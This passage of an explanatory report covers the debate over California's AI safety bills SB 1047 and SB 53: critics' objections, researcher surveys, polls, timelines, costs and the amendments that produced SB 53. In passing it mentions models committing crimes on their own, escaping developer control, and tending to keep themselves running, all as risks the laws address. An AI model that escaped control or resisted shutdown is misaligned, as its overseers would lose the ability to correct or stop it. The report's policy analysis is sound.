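Wiener also told Lofgren that the bill was not about the kind of risk in the Terminator films. This was mostly accurate. The March text did not mention human extinction, and Lovely reported that Wiener, Teri Olle and Sneha Revanur all said they were far more concerned with catastrophes well short of it. But the bill's list of harms included very costly crimes by a model acting on its own, so "machines run amok" is a hostile description with some basis in the text.

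### The staff's rebuttal and the professors' letter

The Judiciary Committee's staff answered Chamber of Progress in April, writing that its claims stood in "direct contrast to the very clear public proclamations from industry leaders and leading academics". They relied on the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement about extinction and on endorsements from Hinton and Bengio. Hinton wrote that when he trained early versions of the algorithms behind today's chatbots forty years earlier, nobody, including him, predicted how far they would progress. He called the risks "very real".

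The rebuttal shows that prominent people believed in the danger, but not that they were right. One of its main exhibits also came from the Center for AI Safety, the sister organisation of a group sponsoring the bill, though the staff did name the Center. The signatures are better evidence than the statement itself, because Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it and had nothing to gain from SB 1047. OpenAI and Google both later opposed the bill.

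In August, Hinton and Bengio joined the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in replying to investors who had called the bill's scenarios science fiction. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain but called them "probable and significant enough" to make safety tests necessary. They added that if the risks were fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for them.

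That last argument holds for only part of the bill. Liability for a catastrophe costs a company nothing if catastrophes never happen, but the company still has to pay for audits, paperwork and shutdown systems. Before the August amendments, which came a week after the professors' letter, the bill also allowed lawsuits when no harm had been done.

### "Still in their infancy"

The Democrats in Congress made a more careful case against the bill than the trade groups. On August 15, Lofgren and seven other California members of the House, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, urged Newsom to veto it. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call.

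Lofgren had explained the point in more detail in her letter to Wiener a week earlier, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She wrote that the bill based liability on tests of whether a model could cause a critical harm, but developers had no standardised test that could reliably confirm this. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models led to mass casualties, and cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor and others on the effects of openly released models. She added that a federal agency, after a public consultation, had just advised the government to monitor openly released models and not to restrict them for now. Her complaint was that nobody could yet measure the danger, and one can take that seriously without thinking the danger is imaginary.

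CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, publicised a statement opposing SB 1047 from what its signers called a "researcher-centric" perspective. The signers objected to "the unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting" and to the methods for assessing what models can do.

Wiener replied that in July NIST had published a detailed draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, and that a legislature that waited for settled standards would never act. Gandhi added that the bill did not require anyone to follow NIST's guidance. The March version had required developers to incorporate "covered guidance", so Lofgren was objecting to a requirement the bill no longer contained. Neither reply fully answers her point, because a draft guide on what to test for does not make the tests reliable, and a developer could pass a poor test in good faith. But unreliable tests are also a reason to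 ask companies to improve them, and the bill gave developers a motive to do so.

Four days after the letter to Newsom, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Speaker of the Assembly that federal rules should control the physical tools needed to make biological or chemical weapons, the most frightening of the harms. They argued that SB 1047 would do little against weapon-makers, since a developer in another state could put a modified model on the internet and Californians could download it. The bill applied to every company doing business in California, wherever it was based, which covered the large developers but not everyone who might modify a published model. They also assumed that the weapon threat was serious enough to need federal rules, which is hard to reconcile with the view that SB 1047 was about science fiction.

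### What the companies and the White House had already accepted

The danger SB 1047 addressed already concerned the White House and the largest AI companies before Wiener introduced the bill. In July 2023 seven companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the Biden administration that they would test their systems before release, with independent experts doing part of the testing. The White House named biosecurity and cybersecurity as two of the main risks to test for. The companies also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff concluded that "the very companies that would be regulated by this bill" had committed to similar safeguards.

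Altman had described such testing to the US Senate two months before the White House announcement. He testified that OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and that outside experts had checked it for, among other things, information that could help spread conventional and unconventional weapons.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government on their training, security and test results. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told Bloomberg that most companies were already testing to comply with the order, and that SB 1047 would turn this into a law that a later president could not rescind (Goldman, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, July 2024). President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

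Wiener's reply to the investors centred on these commitments. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had both campaigned against the bill among startup founders. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z regarding Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) wrote on July 1 that the large laboratories had already publicly agreed to the safety testing the bill required. He wanted the law to require this testing because companies can change voluntary promises when they get new leaders or competitors. He also complained that neither firm had offered a realistic alternative for reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

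Wiener's letter was a good answer to anyone who thought the testing itself absurd, but he was less careful about enforcement. He told the firms that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its precautions "and if a catastrophe then occurs", although the bill did not yet limit lawsuits in that way.

An opponent could discount the companies' promises. A promise to test for weapons is easy to make, pleases the White House and suggests that the product is enormously powerful. Companies that had made the promises also resisted the bill, perhaps because they never took the danger seriously, or perhaps because they did but disliked being regulated by a state. A legislator could not tell which from the promises alone. Dean Ball's argument that the same school of thought had influenced the executive order gives a different reason to doubt the order. But concern about a danger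 is not fringe when a president has ordered companies to report on it and seven of the largest have promised to test for it, even if the concern began among a few people.

### The charge that it was a small movement's belief

Writers who called the bill a product of a doomsday movement were attacking its backers as well as its subject. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* that an AI safety movement with rich backers had won over lawmakers while mainstream experts were busy with their work. It said policymakers were largely unaware of how "disconnected" the Center for AI Safety's account was from the broader AI community. It also quoted the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who said "it almost seems like science fiction to see an actual bill like this" and preferred a narrower law against specific near-term harms.

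*The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in anti-regulation campaigner Brian Chau's newsletter *From the New World*, argues that the bill serves the "baseless, non-empirical concerns of unscientific Doomer billionaires" who believe in human extinction and pay the salaries at the Center for AI Safety. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, made the same point when shown a list of groups linked to effective altruism that supported the bill, writing, "EA just doing EA things."

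Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had more authority than any of them, having shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. On September 9, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies had written to Newsom in support of the bill. VentureBeat reported that LeCun, responding to Hinton's endorsement of their letter, blamed the supporters' "distorted view" on inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps in AI would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". He was disagreeing with people inside the industry about how fast AI will improve, which doesn't fit well with Reason's picture of a movement cut off from the people who build the technology. Inexperience also cannot explain Hinton's view.

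Scientists' positions on the bill also don't reliably show whether they thought the danger was real. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng, who once led Google's main deep-learning group, and Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, all opposed it. Stoica was the first of 228 signatories of *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, who included other Berkeley computer scientists and many startup founders. The three scientists' best-known objections were to the remedy. Li warned that the bill would cripple academic research that depends on openly released models. Stoica objected on safety grounds, saying that it would produce "a more dangerous, less safe world". Ng wanted the law to regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. None of these objections depends on believing that a model could never help someone build a weapon.

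The Judiciary Committee's staff, however, found a precedent from several years before the campaign for SB 1047. In 2017 researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on 23 principles for developing AI, one of which was to recognise that its risks might be catastrophic or existential. About 1,200 experts endorsed the principles, including Hassabis and Stephen Hawking. The California Legislature adopted a resolution endorsing them in 2018, long before Wiener's dinners in San Francisco.

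Critics could fairly reply that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI and other extreme risks, organised the meeting and later supported SB 1047. Reason was right that the same few organisations were repeatedly behind the public statements about catastrophe. But campaigners usually organise open letters, and a small group can collect signatures from many people who agree with it. Finding out how common the belief was requires asking researchers whom no campaigner has selected.

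### What AI researchers told survey-takers

In its response to the veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office cited survey findings that 70% of AI researchers thought safety should have a higher priority in AI research, and that 73% had "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. It did not name the survey, but the figures match those in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts and elsewhere. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

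The 73% figure comes from a question about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. This is close to the first harm on SB 1047's list, so a large majority of respondents shared the worry that O'Boyle called imaginary. Respondents were split on extinction. Depending on how Grace and colleagues asked the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance and expects things to go well is hardly a "doomer" in Chau's sense.

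The survey has weaknesses. Only about 15% of the invited researchers responded, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so. AI Impacts has ties to the effective altruism movement. Machine learning experts are not necessarily good judges of how hard it is to make a virus. The survey also had no question about whether the danger justified a law. Still, respondents qualified by publishing research, not by signing a letter, and even after allowing for substantial bias, too many researchers were worried for the belief to be fringe.

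A smaller survey, Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), came out after the veto. Of the 111 AI experts who responded, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many did not know the arguments, however, and only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as keeping themselves running. The experts who worried least also tended to know least about such ideas. A supporter of the bill could conclude that the sceptics had not looked into the matter, while a critic could answer that people who read a lot about catastrophe mostly do so because they were already worried about it. With 111 respondents, the survey is too small to settle this.

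Both surveys make it hard to defend Reason's description of the worry as disconnected from the AI community, but neither supports the claim that scientists generally expect human extinction.

### Did the bill neglect present harms?

Lofgren made this complaint most plainly in her first letter, writing that SB 1047 was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination, fake sexual images of real people, environmental damage and job losses. She argued that Californians were already suffering some of these harms, so a law that didn't address them was of doubtful use.

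The House critics' description of the bill changed during August. Wiener replied on August 11 that the bill was not about existential risks. In their August 15 letter, the eight House members complained of "extreme misuse scenarios" as well as existential risks. By August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo were objecting that the bill put "speculative misuse" ahead of documented misuse, such as scams and non-consensual pornography, and they no longer used the word "existential" in the complaint. This last description is the most accurate and the hardest to rebut by citing the bill's text.

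Others who wanted a law about present harms made concrete proposals. Ng told Goldman that he would love to see rules against non-consensual deepfake pornography. Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI startup, preferred to discuss autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and criminals who clone a mother's voice to scam her child.

Wiener answered that "you can't do everything in one bill". He told Lofgren that Congress often combines many proposals in a single package, while Sacramento normally considers them one at a time. The session had started with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still alive in August. He listed nine of them, including bills on sexual deepfakes, election deepfakes, child abuse images, the labelling of AI-generated content and discrimination by automated decision tools. He added that several of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of these bills.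 Gandhi, whose group had started out fighting unfair algorithms, agreed with the House members that the state needed laws on deepfakes and misinformation and that SB 1047 was not one, but he wanted both kinds of law.

The session's outcome mostly supports Wiener. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed 17 other AI bills that year, on matters such as deepfakes, data transparency and labelling, according to a lawyer quoted by Roll Call. If SB 1047 had crowded out action on present harms, one would expect a shorter list. A bill in one area Lofgren had named did fail. AB 2930, on discrimination by automated decision tools, died at the end of August after technology and business groups lobbied against it, and there is no sign that SB 1047 was the cause. The complaint is stronger as a point about publicity, since the same lawyer said the vetoed bill "received all the attention".

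Bengio doubted that the two kinds of harm could be kept apart. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, a Fortune op-ed that Wiener's office helped to arrange, Bengio (2024) pointed to an openly released model that people were using at scale to generate child sexual abuse images. The developer had forbidden this in its terms of use but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Bengio took this as a warning about openly releasing much more capable models, although it does not show that those models will be able to make weapons.

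### What Californians told pollsters

Both sides claimed public support. Gandhi wrote to the House members that 77% of likely California voters supported SB 1047, and that 86% of voters nationally thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. Senator Scott Wiener's office claimed that voters of both parties overwhelmingly supported the bill, and that support was even higher among technology workers.

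Gandhi did not name a pollster, but the 77% matches a David Binder Research poll commissioned by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Its question was about a proposal to make companies test AI models for safety risks. Few people oppose testing products for safety, and the question did not mention what the bill might cost or open-source developers' fear of it. Gandhi therefore stretched the result by presenting it as support for SB 1047 itself.

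The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, got the opposite result in its own poll, with 28% in favour and 46% against. Its question described a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups, and a possible loss of jobs and investment. This question was worse than the sponsors' incomplete one because it described duties that hardly any small startup would have had under the bill's cost thresholds.

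Supporters and an opponent of the bill reportedly agreed on the wording of another poll, which is said to have found 62% in favour and 25% against. If so, it is the best of the three polls as a measure of opinion on the bill, because each side had a chance to remove the other's loaded phrases. Its result is much closer to the sponsors' figure than to the Chamber's. But most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so even a fairly worded question could only record their reaction to a few sentences about it. The 86% who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe are better evidence that the belief was not fringe, though thinking a catastrophe possible is not the same as expecting one.

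## Did SB 1047 assume that catastrophe was near?

Someone can accept that AI might one day help to kill thousands of people and still think that a law to prevent this came too early in 2024. Dean Ball made this complaint in a May 2024 podcast debate, The Cognitive Revolution's *Examining SB 1047, California's Proposed AI Legislation*, where he called the bill "premature". He said the United States had at least waited for serious accidents before it regulated nuclear power nearly out of existence, and that AI had not had its Chernobyl.

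"Near" could mean that the next models might be dangerous, that AI would match human abilities within a few years, or that a disaster was likely soon. The drafters plainly believed that the next models might be dangerous, but nothing in the bill's text required believing that a disaster was likely soon.

### What the text looked ahead to

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final version of SB 1047, states in its opening findings that "future development in artificial intelligence" may make it possible to create new weapons of mass destruction. It gives no date or probability for this.

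The size threshold was more specific. Nathan Calvin told 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that the largest models with publicly known figures had used about 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore first apply to the next generation, which he expected in 2025. He also said that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about a hundred times more computation than the last, so a threshold ten times above GPT-4 was only halfway to the next generation. By outside estimates, models began to pass 10^26 in early 2025, and xAI's Grok 3 was probably the first.

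Several of SB 1047's duties, including security against hackers and a written safety protocol, applied before training began. The protocol had to explain how the developer's tests would address the possibility that a covered model could help make another, dangerous one. Few legislators in 2024 would have thought unprompted to worry about AI speeding up AI development. The other requirements reflect more ordinary concerns. Thieves can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist, so security has to come first however far off one thinks catastrophe is.

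The most forward-looking clause covered acts by a model that would be crimes if a person committed them, and it was written for systems that did not yet exist. Nathan Labenz, who hosted the May debate and had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, said that GPT-4 could do little by itself and usually failed at the first obstacle. He expected the next generation to be much better at carrying out plans.

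Other parts of the bill did not assume that catastrophe was near. People already want to make weapons and attack power grids, and the concern for a developer is whether its model makes that easier. The bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Its whistleblower clause protected employees who told the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner that their company was breaking the rules or that its model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That protection is useful whether the danger is one year away or twenty, though less so for an employee with nothing dangerous to report.

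The bill's timetable also suggests that its backers did not expect an immediate catastrophe. Outside audits would start in 2026, a state agency would take over setting the computation threshold in 2027, and developers would have to keep copies of their protocols for five years after withdrawing a model. Labenz suggested that the law should expire after 36 months because people would know much more by then. Calvin replied that the meaning of terms such as "reasonable" would change with practice, and the final bill had no expiry date.

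### What the sponsors and Wiener said about timing

Calvin expressed urgency most clearly when he answered Ball, who wanted scientists to develop testing standards before anyone wrote a law. Calvin said he would love to spend five years on that, but the world might see bioweapon attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure in the meantime. Ball objected that nobody had made a compelling case that five years was too long to wait. Calvin then softened his position somewhat, saying that he paid into a retirement account, planned beyond five years, and thought progress might stall in another "AI winter".

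By late August, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, Calvin was describing a disagreement among scientists and companies over whether severe catastrophes could come within "years rather than decades". He told 80,000 Hours that anyone extremely confident about when such harms would arrive, or that they never would, was not engaging with the question seriously enough. Calvin was campaigning for the bill and had reason to sound moderate, so his first answer in May may be closer to what motivated him, though even then he said only that attacks might happen.

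Dan Hendrycks was the more obvious target for the "doomer" label, but the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction gave no date, so someone who thought the danger was fifty years away could have signed it.

Wiener avoided forecasts. On a Lawfare podcast, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), the host asked for his "p(doom)", the probability he gave to AI causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Wiener gave no number and said "I'm not a doomer". He was thinking of harms such as someone shutting down the electricity grid, which criminals already try to do. His reply was sensible, but it fits the bill's clause on cyberattacks much better than its clause on models acting alone.

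Wiener and Calvin wanted a law early mainly because legislatures are slow. Wiener pointed out that Congress had still not passed a data privacy law or restored net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. California had legislated on both in 2018. Congress could override California's AI safety law at any time by passing its own. Calvin mentioned that Wiener had needed at least three attempts on a much simpler bill, which spared San Francisco prosecutors from having to prove that a car was locked before someone broke into it.

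### The sceptics' case

Ball's best point in May was about the threshold. He said that if GPT-3 had been the most advanced model, the bill's supporters would have been saying the same things about GPT-4, and some people did. He called this a "vibes based argument" for regulating whatever came next. Calvin agreed that GPT-4 had turned out not to be dangerous in this way, but said its developers had been right to test it before they knew that. A rule that always covers the next generation of models will produce false alarms, and the important question is how much of a burden each one imposes. For GPT-4, the burden was some months of testing.

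In August Ball called timelines "the fundamental question". He thought that holding developers liable for what their models could do was a radical break with how America treats software. To justify it, he wanted strong evidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, was coming within five or ten years. He had not seen such evidence, and he cited the slow progress of self-driving cars and the investor Martin Casado's argument that models only fit statistical patterns and would improve less and less as the fit got better. Yann LeCun was blunter. Calvin said that LeCun had called much of the risk science fiction, and LeCun's own remark about how hard the next steps in AI would be was also a claim about timing.

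Ball was not certain, however. He said that accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible and with whom he partly identified, had no good answer if AGI was close. He also objected partly to the state government doing the regulating, and thought that a simplified federal version of SB 1047 could "basically get the job done" for a few years.

His argument has a gap, because most of the harms the bill lists do not require AGI. A model could be poor at most jobs and still give good instructions for making a pathogen. Evidence about AGI matters much more for the clause on autonomous crime than for the clause on weapons.

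Beliefs about timing also did not reliably predict who supported the bill. Labenz noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both seemed to expect very powerful AI quite soon, yet they took different sides on it. Ball thought the two companies mostly disagreed about whether a state should do the regulating.

### If dangerous models are far off, do the duties cost little?

The sponsors' main answer to the sceptics was that if dangerous models were far away, companies would test, find nothing and have no further obligations. If they were close, the tests and safeguards would matter a great deal. Calvin said that supporting the bill, unlike supporting a pause in AI development, therefore did not require a particular view of when the risks would arrive. He compared the bill to starting work on a vaccine when a new virus appears, before anyone knows whether it will spread, and contrasted that with shutting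 down society.

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Calvin for 80,000 Hours, found it "kind of dismissive" to suggest that the bill cost nothing if the risks were not real. Calvin answered that compliance would probably cost a single-digit percentage of what it cost to train the model. He got this estimate from people familiar with the work and gave no breakdown. He also said that people insure their houses without being certain of a fire, and that a few per cent chance of a very bad outcome justified some spending.

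As a rough calculation with invented figures for the risk, suppose the bill lowered the yearly chance of a $500 million harm by one percentage point. That would be worth $5 million a year (0.01 × $500 million). On Calvin's estimate, the bill would cost a developer training one $100 million model a year between $1 million and $9 million. With one such developer, the bill would roughly break even. With five developers paying $3 million each, it would cost $15 million a year, more than the $5 million benefit.

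The minimum damage that counted under SB 1047 was $500 million. If an attack killed 1,000 people and each life is valued at $10 million, the harm is $10 billion, and cutting the attack's annual probability by one percentage point is worth $100 million a year.

The bill's expected benefit depends on how likely dangerous models are to exist in a given year. Suppose the bill cuts the chance of the harm by five percentage points in any year when they do. For someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that they exist this year, the expected reduction is one point (0.2 × 5). For someone who puts the chance at 2%, it is a tenth of a point, worth $500,000 against a $500 million harm and $10 million against a $10 billion harm. If the cost is $15 million, that sceptic still has grounds to vote no, even for the larger harm. The conditional argument makes timelines matter less, because a large enough harm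 can justify the cost at quite low probabilities, but it doesn't make them irrelevant, though Calvin sometimes implied that it did.

If the sponsors were right that the companies already did most of what the bill required, the extra cost would be well below Calvin's estimate, but the extra safety would be smaller too. The benefit would come in the years when a company under commercial pressure would otherwise have cut corners, and nobody can say how often that would happen.

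### Would there be time to legislate later?

Ball thought the case for buying insurance before a fire did not apply to AI, because AI would give some warning. He said that if OpenAI showed GPT-5 doing something frightening, Congress would act rather than sit through three years of models doing terrifying things. He cited the pandemic, when the federal government changed much of the economy within weeks.

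Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who took part in both debates, drew the opposite lesson from the same events. After the first emergency, governments had neglected cheap preparations for the next pandemic, such as nasal vaccines and better monitoring. He worried that a few years of minor AI controversies would leave politicians tired of the subject by the time the serious problem arrived. Calvin thought Congress could move fast, but he feared the result. He expected a small group of national security officials to write something like the Patriot Act in a hurry. SB 1047, by contrast, had been public for most of a year, and strangers on the internet had found mistakes in it.

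Ball accepted this as the main risk of his own approach. The disagreement is hard to settle by argument because it depends on whether the first clear sign of danger will be an alarming test result or an attack. A test result would leave time to legislate, but someone would have to run the test and publish the result, which is much of what SB 1047 would have required.

### What early rules could get wrong

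Ball also worried that early rules would produce bad habits. The state agency that would issue guidance under the final bill mostly handled matters such as personnel and computing for the rest of the government. He imagined it issuing long memos full of flowcharts, which companies would dutifully follow until something nobody had considered went wrong. Rodriguez warned that supporters might use up their political influence on a bill that would look badly designed within a year.

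Calvin replied that the bill let developers choose their own tests, and that cybersecurity would not go out of date in two years. The final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces in full, supports him, since it required developers to re-evaluate their procedures and safeguards every year. However, auditors would have had to follow the agency's regulations, which could have introduced checklists. Calvin also thought political influence was more like a muscle that grows with use, although he admitted that the opponents were building theirs too.

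The claim that the duties cost little is harder to defend for open models. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which opponents sent while the bill still had its pre-training exemption, predicted that openly released models near the frontier would gradually be phased out. Researchers use such models to study safety, so the letter argued that the bill could slow the work it was supposed to encourage. The final bill left the original developer responsible for most modified copies, since few people spend more than $10 million on fine-tuning. A cautious company might keep a harmless model closed because it could not be sure what others would do with it. That loss would occur even if dangerous models were decades away, and Calvin's percentage does not include it.

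Calvin answered that the bill affected open release only if a model cost over $100 million, testing found it could cause a catastrophe, and the developer could not stop people from removing the safeguards. He added that better open models would be available below that price every year. He and Ball both welcomed research by Hendrycks and others on safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which would make it much clearer what reasonable care meant for an open model. Ball noted that the technique seemed to make models slightly less capable.

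The price limit had its own problems. R Street's letter said the cost of a training run is not always clear, and the bill's supporters gave conflicting figures. In May Labenz put the computation for Meta's largest Llama 3 model at about $200 million, while in August Calvin said the best estimates were well under $100 million. The letter also objected that computation gets cheaper so fast that a competitor could train an equivalent model six months later and escape the rules.

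Calvin partly conceded this. The bill assumed that danger would come from very large, expensive systems and that efficiency would improve by a single-digit multiple each year. If the multiple were three, a capability that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $111 million after two years and $37 million after three. The law would then cover the first companies to build a dangerous model, whenever that happened, but would stop covering their imitators within about three years. Calvin did not think any state law could do much about a dangerous model that cost $10,000 to make.

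## What did the sponsors keep and give up in SB 53?

### A change of sponsors

After the veto of SB 1047, Encode and Economic Security California Action returned as sponsors of SB 53, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Neither the committee analyses nor the sponsors' July press release gives a reason for the change. The Action Fund is also missing from the supporters that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) listed in April and from the list of more than fifty names that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) printed in September. Its absence suited sponsors who wanted the bill to look moderate, but the Action Fund may simply have had other priorities.

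The Center's ideas still reached legislators. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) heard the bill in July, its staff quoted Dan Hendrycks on AI systems that manipulate public opinion and cited the Center's 2023 statement on extinction.

### Whistleblowers and CalCompute first

Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that he started SB 53 with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. He said he planned to consider adding more after Newsom's expert working group reported.

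California law already protected employees who reported that their employer was breaking the law. The sponsors argued that this left a gap in AI. A serious hazard in an older industry usually violates some regulation, but an AI company could do something dangerous without breaking any law, leaving an employee who reported it unprotected. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the early bill filled this gap by protecting employees who went to the attorney general, federal authorities or a colleague with power to investigate, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a "critical risk" or that it had misled people about managing one. Critical risk meant a foreseeable and material risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

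The company also had to run an anonymous internal channel and update the whistleblower every month. If an employee showed that reporting had contributed to a dismissal, the company had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The sponsors pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes. They later defended the whole bill in the same way, by pointing to what companies already did.

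SB 53 kept CalCompute in the same form as SB 1047, as a plan for a public computing cluster. A consortium of 14 people from universities, unions, public interest groups and the technology field would report by January 1, 2027 on how to build it, and then dissolve. This work depended on the Legislature funding it. Economic Security California Action kept the provision it cared about most, but the bill did not commit the state to buying any computers.

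The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 before Wiener added any requirement to publish safety plans, so the vote shows little about support for the later text.

### Newsom's experts and the July amendments

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led Newsom's working group. Wiener said that two of its members had opposed SB 1047 and one had been more sympathetic. The group's final report, published on June 17, 2025, argued for a "trust but verify" policy in which developers should disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and outsiders should be able to check. It endorsed no bill, but it recommended incident reports, broader whistleblower protection and independent evaluations. It also asked lawmakers to concentrate on *marginal risk*, meaning danger beyond that already posed by earlier technologies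 such as search engines.

This gave the sponsors something they had lacked in 2024, recommendations from people the governor had chosen, including a prominent critic of their previous bill. On July 8 Wiener amended SB 53 to follow many of the recommendations. Developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a safety and security protocol, a transparency report with each new model, and their assessments of risks from *internal use*. Internal use means a company running a model on its own premises, perhaps before releasing it. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to the attorney general, who from 2027 could update the definition of a covered developer. The bill left the size of the fines blank.

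A week later the Assembly committee made the bill stricter. Its staff compared developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams, and the committee's amendments, which Wiener accepted, added:

- yearly audits by independent outsiders, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop;
- a duty to publish the thresholds at which a company considers a model dangerous, and to tell the state when a model first reaches one;
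- disclosure of whether the company could shut down a model under its control, without any duty to be able to;
- fines of up to $10 million;
- a lower threshold for catastrophic risk, 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of 100.

The committee also exempted companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less, a threshold its staff traced to a transparency proposal Anthropic had published that month. The committee approved the bill 10 to 0.

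The best-known September cuts therefore removed the audits and the $10 million fine, which the committee, not the sponsors, had added to the July 8 text. The sponsors' letter, which staff printed in the same analysis, defended the earlier text as a "low-burden transparency and reporting regime". The sponsors may have welcomed the additions, but their public case for the bill did not depend on them.

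### The September cuts

On September 5, a week before the Legislature's deadline, Wiener narrowed the bill. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns" but did not say who had asked for each cut. The two letters printed in July give some clues about who did. One was from the trade group Chamber of Progress, and the other was from a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it.

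| Provision | After the July hearing | As signed | What the July letters asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | The coalition wanted time to correct mistakes; the letters addressed a text with no figure |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected | The coalition objected to calling them employees |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summaries go to the state in confidence | Both letters objected to detailed disclosure in general |
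| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Nothing; the letters addressed a text without audits |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million | The coalition opposed using a developer's size at all |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | The coalition objected to the attorney general's power |
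| False statements about risk | Banned | Banned, unless made reasonably and in good faith | The coalition wanted the ban limited to intentional ones |

Wiener's amendment removed contractors altogether, which went further than the coalition had asked. The coalition feared that calling contractors employees would cause trouble elsewhere in employment law, and suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both. As the staff pointed out, the amendment left out outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses). These outsiders may be the first to see a danger.

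Between the July and September versions of SB 53, the maximum fine fell by 90% for the worst violations but rose a hundredfold for minor ones. The July version had three levels of fines. A company that unknowingly broke a rule without endangering anyone, for instance by publishing a report late, faced at most $10,000 and had 30 days to correct a first violation. Only repeated, knowing violations that created a risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe could cost $10 million. The September text replaced the levels with a single maximum of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity, and dropped the correction period. The coalition complained that $1 million was excessive for a paperwork error.

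Some cuts made the state less likely to hear about trouble early. The July text required a report of any theft of a model's weights, while the September text required one only if the theft led to death or injury. Wiener also removed the duty to tell the state when a model first reached one of its developer's danger thresholds. That duty would have produced the kind of warning Dean Ball had expected before a disaster. The bill still required developers to publish a summary of test results with each release and, for models in internal use, to send a confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

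The coalition did better on definitions. As it had asked, Wiener merged overlapping terms, counted only harm from a single incident, and excluded information that was already public and harms to which a model had not materially contributed. He kept blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats, which the coalition had also wanted him to exclude.

The governor's staff may also have contributed to the changes. In the governor's office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation" but did not say which parts. The sources of several changes remain unknown, including the higher revenue threshold and a new clause that stops cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

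### What the law requires

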